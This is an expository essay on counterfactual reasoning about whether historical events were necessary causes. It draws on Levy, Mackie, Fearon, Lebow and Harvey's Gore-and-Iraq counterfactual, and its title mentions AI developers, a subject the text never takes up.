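# Testing Whether a Pivotal Event Was Necessary: Counterfactual and Comparative Methods, Applied to AI Developers

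## What it means for an event to be necessary, and how to state the claim

Calling an event necessary for an outcome means claiming that the outcome would not have occurred without it. Suppose a woman's alarm clock fails, she misses the 8.10 train, and she arrives late for a job interview. If she blames the clock, she is claiming that she would have been on time had it worked. She would be wrong if the railway had cancelled the 8.10 that morning, since she would then have been just as late with a working clock. Nobody can rerun the morning to check, so she has to argue from what she knows about the clock, the trains and her own habits.

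Historians and political scientists make the same kind of argument about wars, elections and revolutions. *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (Levy 2015) begins with familiar examples, such as the claims that the First World War would not have happened without the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand and that the United States would not have started the Iraq War of 2003 under President Al Gore. Herodotus already thought that the Persians would have conquered Greece if the Athenians had not beaten them at Salamis in 480 BCE. Each of these claims is a counterfactual, a conditional whose first half, the antecedent, is contrary to fact (the assassination fails). The second half is the consequent (no war follows). Before anyone can test such a claim, its author has to settle what kind of cause the event is supposed to be and what exactly would have been absent without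 it.

### Necessary causes and other causes

Goertz and Levy (2005), in *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies*, give the standard form of the claim, which they call the necessary-condition counterfactual: if X had not occurred, Y would not have occurred. A writer who says "X was necessary for Y" is therefore also saying that Y would not have occurred without X. Goertz and Levy exclude necessity that holds by definition. For example, only a man can be a king, but that follows from the meaning of "king" and does not explain why anyone became one.

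Writers seldom use the word "necessary" when they claim that an event was necessary. Goertz and Levy find the claim in phrases such as "permissive cause", "made possible" and "window of opportunity", and often in hedged form. One historian of July 1914 wrote that in the absence of any one of a series of decisions the crisis "might have been averted". The hedge makes the claim probabilistic (without X, Y would have been much less likely) but does not change its structure. "Made possible" is ambiguous, since a writer may use it loosely and allow that something else could also have made the outcome possible. In that loose sense X was not necessary, and the reader has to work out from the context which sense the writer meant.

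Necessity is only one of the relations people can mean when they call something a cause. *The Logic of Historical Explanation in the Social Sciences* lists five types of cause that historical explanations normally use: necessary but not sufficient, sufficient but not necessary, both necessary and sufficient, and two compound types called INUS and SUIN.

A sufficient cause brings about the outcome whenever it is present. Unplugging a lamp is sufficient to put it out, but so is a power cut, so we can't infer from a cause's sufficiency what happens when it is missing. As Levy points out, "if X, then Y" does imply "if no Y, then no X" (a lamp that is still lit has not been unplugged), but someone asking whether X mattered wants to know whether "if no X, then no Y" is true. Removing one sufficient cause removes one way the outcome could happen, which presumably makes the outcome less likely but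 doesn't rule it out.

Goertz and Levy call a factor a contributing cause if it belongs to a set of factors that are together sufficient for the outcome but is not itself necessary. When a bill passes by 60 votes to 40, each of the 60 votes contributes to the majority, but the bill would still have passed if any one of them had been missing.

The INUS condition comes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, whose *Causes and Conditions* (1965) describes a house fire that investigators trace to a short circuit. The short circuit was not sufficient for the fire, because the house would not have burned if there had been nothing inflammable near the wiring, or if there had been a sprinkler in the right spot. It was not necessary for a fire in that house either, because somebody could have knocked over a lighted oil stove. The investigators mean that the short circuit, the inflammable material and the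 absence of a sprinkler were together enough to start the fire, and that the other conditions would not have started it without the short circuit. The short circuit was an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition which was itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*. In Mackie's notation, the fire occurs if and only if (A and X) or Y, where A is the short circuit, X is the rest of that combination of conditions, and Y stands for every other combination that would have set the house alight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* reads Mackie as proposing that a cause is at least an INUS condition.

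A SUIN condition reverses this construction. It is a *sufficient* but *unnecessary* part of a factor that is *insufficient* but *necessary*. For example, an airline requires a passenger on an international flight to have an accepted travel document, but she also needs a ticket to board. A passport is a SUIN condition for boarding because it meets the document requirement, but on some routes an identity card would meet it too.

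*The logic of counterfactual analysis in case-study explanation* (Mahoney and Barrenechea, 2019) compares the counterfactuals for these types and concludes that the necessary and SUIN kinds are the most useful for testing hypotheses about single cases. The house fire suggests one reason. Removing an INUS condition leaves the other packages intact, so whether the fire would have started anyway depends on whether one of them was also present. For the passenger, the question is narrower, since we need to know only whether she had an identity card in her bag.

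### Necessary in one case and necessary in every case

House fires can start without a short circuit, but the short circuit may well have been necessary for this one. Mackie holds that a statement like "the short circuit caused the fire" often contains four claims: that the short circuit belongs to a set of conditions sufficient for fire, that it occurred, that the other conditions in the set were present, and that no sufficient set without the short circuit was present on the occasion. Its necessity depends on the fourth claim. If no oil stove was about to fall over and nobody was playing with matches, then without the short circuit this house would not have burned on this day. Mackie calls such an event "necessary *post factum*", a term he takes from the philosopher Konrad Marc-Wogau and widens a little.

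He widens it because of a cricket example. A team's wicket-keeper, who is also one of its good batsmen, is injured and does not bat in the second innings. His substitute as wicket-keeper then drops a vital catch. Either his failure to bat or the dropped catch would have been enough to lose the match, so neither was necessary for the defeat. The injury was necessary, because it caused both. Two people discussing the same match should therefore give opposite answers about whether the event was necessary if one describes it as "he could not bat" and the other as "he got hurt".

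Whether a claim of necessity covers one case or every case determines what counts as evidence. The proposition that democracies do not go to war with each other makes the presence of at least one non-democracy a necessary condition of all wars, so a single war between two democracies would refute it. But a second house that burned down because of an oil stove does not refute the claim about the first house. To do that, a critic has to show that something in the first house would have started a fire that day anyway. A condition that is necessary in every case is necessary in each one, but the reverse does not hold. Many arguments about pivotal events go wrong by treating a case where the outcome occurred without X as proof that it could have occurred without X in the case at hand.

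Two traditions in the study of causation differ in the same way. Goertz and Levy quote the philosopher David Lewis, who defined causation through counterfactuals and confined his analysis to particular cases. They contrast him with the statistician Paul Holland, who saw an "unbridgeable gulf" between Lewis's question, whether A is a cause of B, and his own, what the effect of A is. A well-known textbook on social science methods gives the example of rerunning the 1998 congressional race in one New York district many times. Across those runs, a candidate's verbal gaffe is noise around the incumbent's average advantage, and the statistician is right to treat it that way. Someone explaining why the incumbent lost that one race could still say, perhaps correctly, that he would have won without the gaffe. Mahoney (2012) phrases the single-case question as "Was X a cause of Y in case Z?", and claims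 about pivotal events answer that question.

### Necessary but trivial

A house could not have burned without oxygen, but that is too trivial for an investigator to report. Goertz and Levy therefore say that an analyst must show that X was necessary for Y, and then show separately that it was not trivially necessary.

Mackie's notion of a causal field, the range of cases within which a cause is supposed to make a difference, offers one explanation of why the oxygen is trivial. "What causes influenza?" can mean what separates people who catch it from people in general who do not. It can also mean why, when the virus is present, some people fall ill and others stay well. In that case the virus is part of the background and cannot be the answer. Investigators of a house fire are in effect comparing the house on the day it burned with the same house on the days it did not, and oxygen was present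 on all of those days.

History has a more troublesome version, usually called the problem of Cleopatra's nose. Pascal remarked that if her nose had been shorter, the face of the earth would have changed, supposedly because Antony would have been less infatuated. In *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, Fearon (1991) asks whether the gene for the length of her nose was therefore a cause of the First World War. It passes the formal test, if one believes the story, but so do countless other details of the ancient world. Fearon considers two solutions. The first reserves the word "cause" for things that regularly produce the effect and calls the rest "conditions". He notes that this conflicts with ordinary speech, because if a falling shingle killed a man, we would have to say that a skull fracture caused his death and the shingle was only a condition. The second solution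 asks how much more likely the event made this outcome than the other possible ones. Cleopatra's long nose made a war in 1914 no more likely than a vast number of other histories, so it doesn't count as a cause. An accident can still be a cause on this test, as in Fearon's example of a monkey whose bite kills a king, after which the successor starts a war.

The second option is better for studying pivotal events, since the first would exclude most assassinations and close elections before anyone had examined them. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, by García-Montoya and Mahoney, takes a similar approach, defining a critical event as a contingent event that is causally important for an outcome in a particular case. It measures both contingency and causal importance by reference to possible cases, meaning alternative versions of the one real case.

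Contingency is the share of possible cases in which the event does not happen. If it happens in 80 per cent of them, its contingency is 20 per cent, and few people would find it surprising. Levy judges that on the morning of 28 June 1914 a failed attempt on the archduke's life was more likely than a successful one, which would put the contingency of the assassination above 50 per cent. Expectations about how likely an event was may come from a theory, a statistical model or common sense. *Critical Event Analysis in Case Study Research* (García-Montoya and Mahoney, 2023) offers guidelines for deriving them from theory.

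To count as important, an event must score substantially above 50 per cent on necessity or sufficiency, and substantially above zero on both. To estimate necessity, the analyst looks for the version of history closest to the real one in which the event is missing and the outcome still happens. The more far-fetched that version is, the more necessary the event. To estimate sufficiency, the analyst keeps the event, changes accidental features of the surroundings, and asks how large a change it takes to prevent the outcome. Oxygen scores very high on necessity for a house fire, because a house would need a miracle to burn without it. It scores close to zero on sufficiency, because houses are normally full of air and not on fire, so no change is needed to get that result. Oxygen therefore doesn't count as important, because it fails the requirement to score substantially above zero on both.

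The definition is broader than that of a necessary cause, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose lightning burns down a warehouse a week before a planned demolition, and one in four planned demolitions falls through. The lightning was unexpected and enough by itself to destroy the building. As an explanation of why the site was empty at the end of the month, it scores high on sufficiency but only about 25 per cent on necessity, because the site would probably have been empty anyway. Those scores may still be enough to make it a critical event. A writer who calls an event "critical" or "a turning point" could mean that either score is high, so it helps to check which.

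The percentages also call for caution, because nobody can count possible cases, García-Montoya and Mahoney do not quantify "substantially", and analysts with different theories will start from different expectations. The thresholds are best understood as a way to make an analyst judge separately how necessary, how sufficient and how surprising the event was. García-Montoya and Mahoney do not claim that every outcome has a critical event behind it. They treat it as an empirical question whether a surprising outcome came from a critical event or from many small, unexceptional causes pushing in the same direction.

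### Fixing the event, the outcome, the date and the contrast

Levy shows how much the claim "Without Sarajevo there would have been no war" leaves unspecified. The assassination could have failed to happen in at least four ways. Gavrilo Princip, the assassin, might have fired and missed. He might have missed the archduke but killed the archduke's wife, Sophie. The first bomb of the day might still have gone off, but Princip might never have fired. Or there might have been no attempt at all.

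These versions leave Austria-Hungary in different situations that summer. If only Sophie dies, it has a murder to avenge and a bereaved heir to the throne who may or may not want a war over it. If there is a bomb but no one in the archduke's car dies, Vienna still has a plot to investigate and a trail that might lead to Serbia. Only the fourth version removes the grievance entirely. An analyst who uses that version to argue that peace would have held has not shown that the archduke's death was necessary for the war, since the missing grievance might be what kept the peace.

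The same problem arises in claims about people. Goertz and Levy quote the political scientist John Mueller on Adolf Hitler, who might have gone into art, died of gas in 1918 or influenza in 1919, been hit by the bullet that struck the man marching next to him in the 1923 putsch, or lost office at almost any time before September 1939. Mueller expects the same outcome in every case. But a Germany in which Hitler never became a politician differs greatly from one that loses him in the summer of 1939, with his party in power and his army built. An argument that works for the first would need substantial changes to work for the second.

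The outcome also needs to be specified precisely. "No war" in 1914 might mean no local war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, or no world war, and it might refer to that summer or to the next several years. An event can be necessary for one of these wars but not another. In Levy's analysis of the July crisis, as Goertz and Levy report it, German support for Austria-Hungary was necessary for a war of any kind in 1914. Russian intervention was necessary only for the continental war and the world war that grew out of it. Germany's assumption that Britain would stay neutral in the early stages was necessary for the world war. Showing that the local war would have happened without a particular Russian decision therefore does not refute the claim that the decision was necessary for the larger war.

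The claim also needs a date by which the outcome must have occurred. The alarm clock, for example, made no difference to whether the woman was ever late for anything. Richard Ned Lebow, who thinks the assassination was necessary, gives a date. He argues that without the assassination, Germany would quite likely still have been at peace with its neighbours in 1917. A reader can test that against what is known of German planning and of other crises that might have occurred. Without a date, it is unclear whether a later war counts as the same war, so a defender of the claim can dismiss any such war and a critic can cite it. Much of the long dispute over whether 1914 was avoidable is about whether a later crisis would have triggered the war anyway.

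Finally, Fearon advises naming the alternative outcome. He observes that anyone who explains why an event occurred is explaining why it occurred *rather than* something else, even if the alternative is left unstated. For example, one could ask why interwar Germany became a fascist dictatorship rather than a liberal democracy like England, a social democracy like Sweden, or a traditional dictatorship like Austria under Dollfuss. These three questions could have different answers. A factor that ruled out democracy in Germany might have been compatible with either kind of dictatorship, in which case it was necessary for the absence of democracy but has little to do with fascism in particular. The alternative does not need an exhaustive description, as long as the reader knows what variation the hypothesis is meant to explain.

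With all four fixed, the claim about Sarajevo might be that if Princip had missed both passengers on 28 June 1914, the great powers would have ended that year at peace with one another, and the quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia would have been settled or confined to those two countries. Whether or not this claim is true, it is clear what would make it false.

Levy recommends a moderate degree of specificity, because each added detail makes an antecedent less likely to have come about and a long chain of consequences multiplies uncertainty. If each of five steps has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the last has about a one in three chance of happening. Mahoney and Barrenechea find a related tension in how generally to describe the event, because the counterfactuals that would be most important if true tend not to be the most plausible. For example, it is easy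 to imagine that Princip missed, but people dispute how much that would have mattered. The absence of Serbian nationalism would explain far more, but it is very hard to imagine.

### Occurrence, timing, form and size

An event can be necessary for an outcome's timing, form or size without being necessary for the outcome to happen at all. Writers often word the weaker claim, about timing, form or size, as if it were the stronger claim that the outcome would never have happened without the event. Archie Brown avoids this in his verdict on Mikhail Gorbachev, which Goertz and Levy cite as a necessary-condition argument. Brown writes that if no real reformer had taken over the Communist Party in 1985, the Soviet Union would certainly have changed later than it did, and the process might easily have taken longer and killed more people. He is sure about the timing and fairly confident about the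 form, but he does not claim in that sentence that reform would never have come without Gorbachev.

A necessity claim can also be about an event's size. Mueller adds in a parenthesis that removing Hitler might have prevented "history's greatest war" even as late as May 1940. Germany had by then been at war with Britain and France for eight months, so his claim can only hold if the outcome is the scale the war eventually reached. Hein Goemans makes a similar argument about the duration of the First World War. He suggests that if Germany had not been a semi-repressive and moderately exclusionary regime, the fighting would have ended before 1918, probably in 1917. He concedes that such claims are notoriously hard to evaluate.

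How narrowly a writer describes the outcome can decide in advance whether an event counts as necessary. If the outcome is "the war that Austria-Hungary began over the murder of its heir", the murder was necessary by definition, just as being a man is necessary for being a king. If the outcome is "some war between great powers in the first half of the twentieth century", hardly any single event could have been necessary. In both cases the answer depends on the wording and not on the evidence. It is useful to first choose an outcome between these extremes that people had reason to care about before they had a theory of its causes, such as a general European war in 1914 or the end of one-party rule by 1991, and only then ask whether the event was necessary for it.

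### The objection that historians should leave such questions alone

Many historians have refused to ask counterfactual questions. Michael Oakeshott called counterfactual history "a monstrous incursion of science into the world of history". A. J. P. Taylor held that "a historian should never deal in speculations about what did not happen". E. H. Carr dismissed counterfactual history as a parlour game. Levy takes Carr to sum up the case against it, which he sorts into three complaints: the choice of the pivotal moment is arbitrary, the story of what follows is speculation, and the exercise tends to serve the preferences of whoever performs it.

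The usual reply is that historians rely on counterfactuals whenever they name a cause. Max Weber made this argument early in the twentieth century against the historian Eduard Meyer, who thought it pointless to ask what would have happened if Bismarck had not decided on war in 1866. Weber answered that the question bears on how much causal significance the decision had among countless other factors, and that a historian who credits Bismarck with the war has already taken a view on it. Taylor, for example, also wrote that only one decision turned the little Balkan conflict of 1914 into a European war, and that was Germany's decision to mobilise. This is hard to read as anything but a claim that the conflict would otherwise have stayed in the Balkans. Carr himself described the study of history as a study of causes.

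Fearon puts the reply in statistical terms. One case and one proposed cause leave nothing to compare, so an analyst who wants to support a causal claim must add cases, either real ones from elsewhere or an imagined version of the same one. Levy is a little more guarded and says that *nearly* all causal statements imply a counterfactual, since a claim that a cause was merely sufficient does not imply that the outcome would have failed to occur without it.

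The reply works against historians who name causes but forbid counterfactuals, but not against those willing to stop naming causes. That position is consistent, though very few historians hold it in practice. The reply also does not resolve Carr's complaint about self-serving choices, the most serious of the three. Livy, for example, argued that Alexander the Great would have lost had he invaded Rome, and some scholars read the passage as a veiled criticism of the great-man view of history and possibly of Augustus. Levy concedes that such choices are a danger, calls the resulting arguments "counterfactuals of convenience", and proposes rules about which antecedents an analyst may use and how to argue from them.

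Carr was hostile to counterfactuals partly because he favoured explanations from large social forces, and he thought counterfactuals helped people who explain history by accidents. But counterfactuals can also support explanations from large forces. In his book on the Iraq War, Frank Harvey imagines that Al Gore won the 2000 American election, which a few ballots in Florida could have brought about. He then examines Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, the intelligence failures and the public mood, and concludes that President Gore would probably have gone to war as well.

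## Rewriting history as little as possible

Harvey's study of a Gore presidency follows a procedure that many political scientists recommend for counterfactuals. Its main requirement, the minimal-rewrite rule, is that the imagined history should differ from the real one as little as possible. An example in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (Lebow 2000) shows why each step matters. In October 1962, President Kennedy responded to the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba with a naval blockade. Someone might claim that Kennedy was necessary for that restraint because Richard Nixon, whom he had narrowly beaten in 1960, would have bombed the missile sites.

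The analyst first chooses a branching point, the moment at which the imagined history leaves the real one, which here is the election of November 1960. Then she makes the smallest change that removes the event, moving a few votes so that Nixon wins. Next she lists what else must change. Nixon was more hawkish than Kennedy, and his secretary of defence would not have been Robert McNamara, who argued for restraint. These differences seem to support the claim, but a more hawkish president might well have sent American forces to save the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in April 1961. If they had overthrown Fidel Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba to put missiles in.

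The last two steps are to project a short way forward and to compare the result with what happened. In this case the projection never reaches the decision the analyst wanted to compare, because President Nixon might have had no missile crisis to handle. Someone who skipped the list and put Nixon in the White House in October 1962 would have missed this.

### Where the rule comes from

Max Weber described the core of the procedure in a 1905 essay. The historian imagines that one or a few of the actual causes had been different and asks whether the same effect "would be expected", judging by what she knows of how people usually behave. Levy and Lebow credit Weber with the advice to change as little as possible. According to Reiss (2009), in *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments, and Singular Causal Analysis in History*, Weber does not say exactly how the historian should remove the event.

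The phrase "minimal rewrite" comes from Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin, who edited a volume of counterfactual thought experiments about world politics in 1996. They made it one of several rules. An analyst should also state the claim clearly, make mutually consistent assumptions, and respect established theories and statistical regularities. The generalisations she relies on should be "projectable", meaning that they also correctly predict cases she has not yet looked at.

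Levy keeps most of this list in his 2015 version. He treats statistical support and projectability as part of a theory being well established, and he adds closeness in time, a search for later events that might restore the outcome, and a comparison with rival counterfactuals. He also stresses that the minimal-rewrite rule applies only to the antecedent. The imagined outcome may differ enormously from the real one or not at all, and the purpose of the exercise is to find out which.

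The rule serves the same purpose as controls in an experiment. An analyst who changes five things at once cannot tell which one made the difference. Zhao, in *Counterfactual History & The Minimal Rewrite Rule*, suggests that the rule steers historians towards "modular" parts of the past, where they can change one cause without disturbing the others. She contrasts these with outcomes that a long history had made almost inevitable. Sauropod dinosaurs, for example, were huge because of their body shape, their egg-laying and pressure from predators, so anyone who imagines small sauropods must alter all of these too. Zhao offers this as a hypothesis to check case by case.

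Mahoney and Barrenechea restate the rule in terms of sets and possible worlds. They argue that when an analyst compares two necessary conditions, the logic tends to favour small and contingent events. In an invented example, a general war breaks out in 20 of 100 possible versions of European history up to the end of 1914, and Serbian nationalism and the assassination of Franz Ferdinand are both necessary for it. Both are therefore present in all 20. If nationalism is present in 95 of the 100 versions and the assassination in only 30, war follows in about a fifth of the versions with nationalism and two thirds of those with the assassination. The assassination is therefore much closer to being sufficient as well as necessary. It is also easier to imagine away, because 70 of the versions already lack it. But the comparison assumes that both conditions were necessary, and whether a small event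 was necessary is usually the point in dispute.

### What makes an antecedent plausible

Levy adds, as a corollary to the rule, that the more likely the imagined event was beforehand, and the less likely the real one, the better the rewrite. Upsets are therefore good starting points for counterfactuals. The Persians had far more ships at Salamis, so a Persian victory is easy to imagine. So is a German victory on the Marne in September 1914, or a Spanish Armada that did not meet unexpected shifts in the wind.

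Sudden deaths and close elections are also useful because they replace a leader while leaving the country's institutions and rivals much as they were. Lebow compares two ways of removing Ronald Reagan to assess how much he contributed to the end of the Cold War. One is to let the bullet that hit him in 1981 lodge a few millimetres closer to a vital organ. The other is to undo his large election victory in 1980. The bullet is clearly the better choice, because undoing the election would take a complicated story with many steps.

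Changing a country's political system or culture usually means rewriting too much history. Levy's example is the claim that there would have been no Cold War if the Soviet Union had been a democracy. Anything that could have made it a democracy by 1945 would have changed so much else that nobody could attribute the absence of a Cold War to democracy alone. Political scientists call these "miracle" counterfactuals because they include no explanation of how the imagined world could have arisen from the real one. They can help someone work out what a theory implies, but they are poor evidence about a single case.

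Lebow points out that one unrealistic alteration can be worse than several small realistic ones, so counting the changes isn't enough. He objects to changing Cleopatra's nose because nothing in the situation gave anyone a reason to expect a different one. He also warns that an antecedent can look modest but depend on large changes in other conditions. For example, some historians have argued that timely public health measures could have saved many lives during the Black Death. But fourteenth-century towns would have had to believe that human action could affect the spread of disease, and then stop travel and trade over their merchants' objections. Europeans did not use large-scale quarantines against plague until the eighteenth century.

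### Which options were available

When the event is a decision, the analyst has to say which other decisions were open to the people involved. The historian Niall Ferguson's strict test admits only alternatives that contemporaries considered and recorded in writing. This keeps out much hindsight. But as Lebow objects, it also limits the historian to literate elites and to leaders who felt safe enough to write their thoughts down, and it excludes accidents, oversights and impulsive acts altogether. For example, the test would rule out asking what would have happened if the archduke's driver had not taken a wrong turn in Sarajevo, because nobody wrote about that possibility beforehand.

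Ferguson does not always follow the test himself. In *The Pity of War* he argues that Germany might have avoided the First World War by adopting General Ludendorff's 1913 plan to add 300,000 men to the army. Lebow replies that the German chancellor never seriously considered the plan, and that Ferguson calls the necessary spending "politically impossible".

Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen, who study turning points in the history of institutions, set a different limit. They accept only policy options that were available, that the relevant people considered, and that lost narrowly. This works well for a cabinet vote but is of little use where nobody voted. The historian Paul Schroeder is more permissive. He wants historians to examine alternatives that contemporaries could have acted on in the circumstances, including those they missed or failed to take seriously. People can misjudge what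 is possible. Virmajoki (2024), in *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals*, notes that few people at the end of the nineteenth century thought fundamental changes in physics were plausible, shortly before those changes came.

Levy accepts counterfactuals in which a leader takes an option he actually neglected, if the analyst explains why he neglected it. The rewrite is still small if a message to him went astray in an office that normally worked, or if he was erratic and ignored the option for no clear reason. If he ignored it because he thought it would cost too much or that voters would punish him, the analyst has to change the leader's beliefs or the voters too. Levy's condition seems the most useful of these tests because it separates options people missed by accident from those they had good reason to leave alone, which is often impossible from a written record.

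### Assumptions that can be true together

An imagined history contains many assumptions besides the antecedent. The philosopher Nelson Goodman used "cotenability" for the requirement that they be compatible with the antecedent and with one another. The standard example of failing this requirement is the economic historian Robert Fogel's *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), which concluded that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly without railways. Fogel argued that Americans would have dug more canals and would have had a strong incentive to develop the internal combustion engine and the motor car sooner.

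Jon Elster, a political theorist, objected that a society able to build motor cars would also have been able to build railways. Fogel therefore needed technology to be backward enough to rule out the locomotive and advanced enough to produce the car. Lebow quotes Elster's general lesson that the theory behind a counterfactual must be weak enough to allow the antecedent and strong enough to give a definite conclusion.

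How serious this objection is depends on what Fogel was trying to show. It doesn't apply to the canals, since Americans were already digging them before they had railways. Levy mentions a possible defence of including the cars: laws, financial regulations or political pressure might have blocked railways but not other inventions. Richard Evans, a historian generally hostile to counterfactuals, defends Fogel on different grounds. In a passage Virmajoki quotes, Evans says that Fogel was taking railways' contribution out of a statistical model to measure it, not imagining an America without them. On that reading the cars hardly matter, but Fogel's result then estimates what railways added to the economy and gives little idea of what Americans would have done without them.

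The same mistake is easy to make in political history. John Mueller argued that the superpowers would have kept the peace without nuclear weapons, and he examined real Cold War events, including the Cuban missile crisis, to see whether any would have ended differently. Lebow doubts that Khrushchev would have sent missiles with conventional warheads to Cuba, since they could not have deterred an American invasion and might have provoked one. The crisis probably would not have happened without nuclear weapons, so its peaceful end cannot support Mueller's argument.

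### Projecting a short way forward

Once the analyst has settled the antecedent and the changes that accompany it, she has to say what would have happened next. She has no documents from the imagined world, so she needs generalisations about how people, governments or economies behave. Tetlock and Belkin asked for well-established theoretical laws. Levy observes that the study of international relations has very few, and he accepts more limited generalisations that hold under the conditions of the case, if their implications can be tested elsewhere. Without such tests, an analyst can invent a rule of behaviour that gives the answer she wants. Lebow cites studies showing that this was common in American writing about the Soviet Union during the Cold War, when a widespread belief that Moscow was bent on expansion made scholars receptive to weak counterfactuals.

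The projection also has to start from accurate facts. At the branching point, everything except the rewrite stays as it really was, including people's beliefs, their rivals' strength, the state of the economy and the public mood. Levy therefore expects the analyst to know the case as well as any historian of it.

Projections become less reliable the further they go. The historian Ian Kershaw recommends "short-range counterfactuals", and Fearon would consider only cases in which the analyst understands the mechanisms well and the time and distance are too short for many of them to interact. Lebow illustrates the problem with a longer chain in which Mozart lives to 65 and creates a new artistic style, other artists copy it, Romanticism loses ground, nationalism weakens with it, and Europe escapes both world wars and the Holocaust. Even if each step had a 50% chance of happening, the final result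 would be very improbable.

Lebow adds that the low probability of one alternative world does not make the real world inevitable, because many other alternatives were possible. An analyst who claims that an event was necessary should therefore say whether she is predicting a specific world or any world without the outcome. Ferguson describes a specific world when he suggests that Europe might have come to resemble the present European Union if Britain had stayed out of the war in 1914, which requires a long series of events to all happen. The claim that the war would not have become a world war only rules out an outcome, so several different histories would make it true.

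Some scholars think the demand for closeness to actual history goes too far. The political scientist Steven Weber argues that it encourages comfortable changes to familiar variables, and that anyone who understood the mechanisms well enough to apply it would no longer need counterfactuals. The first complaint is fair, but the second seems exaggerated, since someone can know a good deal about how governments respond to ultimatums and still have to work out what a particular government would have done in a particular week.

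### Would President Gore have invaded Iraq?

Harvey's *Explaining the Iraq War* applies these criteria to the 2003 invasion. It tests a common explanation, which Harvey calls "neoconism", that the war required an administration dominated by neoconservatives, who favoured using American power against hostile regimes, alone if necessary. If that is right, a Gore presidency would have been enough to prevent the war. A Gore presidency meets the criteria for an antecedent about as well as any could, so the dispute is over Harvey's argument that Gore would have gone to war too.

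Dawisha (2013), in *Ideology, Realpolitik, and US Foreign Policy*, gives a favourable account of Harvey's evidence, which starts with Gore's views. In April 2000, while campaigning, Gore said that there could be no comprehensive peace while Saddam Hussein stayed in power and that American policy was to see him gone. In 2002 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that the United States should meet global challenges with others if possible and alone if necessary. Harvey fills two long appendices with statements like these and two more with statements by Gore's likely advisers, most of whom also saw Saddam as a threat. In October 2002 Congress authorised Bush to use force, with many Democrats in favour, and Harvey expects that it would have given Gore the same authorisation.

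The intelligence would have been much the same too. Critics of Bush focus on three false claims, about Iraqi links to al-Qaeda, aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, and uranium from Africa. Harvey answers that these were a small fraction of the hundreds of estimates by American, British, European and United Nations bodies, and that nearly all the estimates were badly wrong because inspectors had left Iraq in 1998 and analysts were working from old data. As late as 6 March 2003, the chief UN weapons inspector, Hans Blix, presented a report with 175 pages of unresolved disarmament issues.

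Saddam contributed to the confusion because he wanted Iran and Israel to think he might still have weapons of mass destruction. He destroyed the weapons but also the records of their destruction, and he kept his scientists from leaving the country. He also believed the Americans would not fight a ground war. Harvey doubts that a different American president would have changed these calculations.

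Harvey (2012), in *Author's Response to H-Diplo*, a reply to a review by Lebow, argues that Gore could have ended up at war with Iraq without wanting to. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, he argues, any president would have wanted inspectors back in Iraq. In his view, the only way to get them there with strong powers was to go to the United Nations and Congress and threaten force, as Bush did, and after that each reasonable step led to the next. Dawisha, a specialist on Iraq, finds the argument compelling, though he defers to others on American national security.

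Lebow admired the method but doubted the conclusion. He asked whether a Gore administration would have exploited the attacks as Bush's did, or pursued al-Qaeda in a way that left Iraq in a different position. Harvey replied that quicker success in Afghanistan would have freed Gore's team to turn to Iraq sooner. Lebow also warned against taking politicians' statements at face value. Harvey agreed that such statements are not sufficient evidence, but said he had found many pointing towards war and almost none pointing away from it. One reader of a blog post about the book recalled Gore saying in January 2003 that the war should not be started. If so, this is a counterexample, although a defeated candidate's statements about his rival's war are also weak evidence of what he would have done in office.

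Lebow's most damaging objection is about public opinion. Harvey uses polls to show that Gore would have faced pressure to act, but Lebow thinks the public was concerned largely because Bush's officials constantly drew attention to Iraq. If so, Harvey's counterfactual removes the Bush administration but keeps one of its effects, which is a failure of cotenability. Harvey answers that officials and members of Congress under three administrations had described Iraq as a serious threat, and that support for Bush rose when he adopted the multilateral approach that Gore also favoured. This shows that Gore could have found support for inspections backed by force, but not that he would have tried to build support for an invasion.

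Saunders (2013), a political scientist who studies how presidents choose their wars, thinks that Harvey neglects what kind of war Gore would have considered. Bush disdained nation-building and expected a limited operation, whereas Gore talked repeatedly about the need to rebuild Iraq afterwards. A president who expects a long and difficult reconstruction may decide against invading. In a follow-up on the blog Duck of Minerva (2013), she was "highly skeptical" that Gore would have gone in. She argued that Democrats' support for Bush once he had put Iraq on the agenda is weak evidence that they would have put it there themselves.

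On this evidence, Harvey makes a good case that President Gore would have confronted Iraq over inspections, but an invasion is much less certain. The war began more than two years after the election, when inspectors were back in Iraq and somebody had to decide that they had failed. That decision depended heavily on the president's own judgement, which the counterfactual changes. Harvey has not shown that the war would have happened without Bush, but he has shown that anyone who says a few different ballots in Florida would have prevented the war needs an argument for it. As Levy says, how easily the antecedent could have happened is a separate question from how likely the consequent would then have been.

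Dawisha proposes a different rewrite, in which Saddam lets the inspectors work freely and there is no invasion. The consequent is probably more secure than Harvey's, but the antecedent is worse. Dawisha explains that Saddam considered America his "specialty" and that officials who questioned him risked prison or worse. Under Levy's condition for neglected options, this is a large rewrite, because the analyst would have to change how Iraq was governed before anyone could give Saddam better advice.

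### Two objections to the rule

Schroeder objects that a minor counterfactual changes too little to explain what happened and a major one changes too much. Levy replies that small events can have profound consequences, citing the 1914 assassination, the 2000 election and several battles. The first two are awkward examples because, although each requires only a small change to history, the size of its effect is disputed. Harvey disputes the effect of the election, and Levy himself suspects that Germany would have gone to war within a few years even if the assassination had failed.

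Levy's other reply is stronger. If a careful analysis finds that a different leader or decision would have made little difference, that is also worth knowing. Even asking whether an antecedent requires only a small rewrite of history can be informative. Someone who wonders whether the United States would have entered the First World War without German submarine attacks soon has to ask what would have made Germany give them up, which means studying German politics and attitudes to risk.

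Schroeder instead starts from the outcome and asks what would have had to change to prevent it. He concludes that the changes needed to prevent the First World War were too many and too difficult. Levy accepts this as an equally valid kind of counterfactual analysis. It suits someone who wants to know how firmly fixed an outcome was, whereas the minimal rewrite suits someone asking about a particular event.

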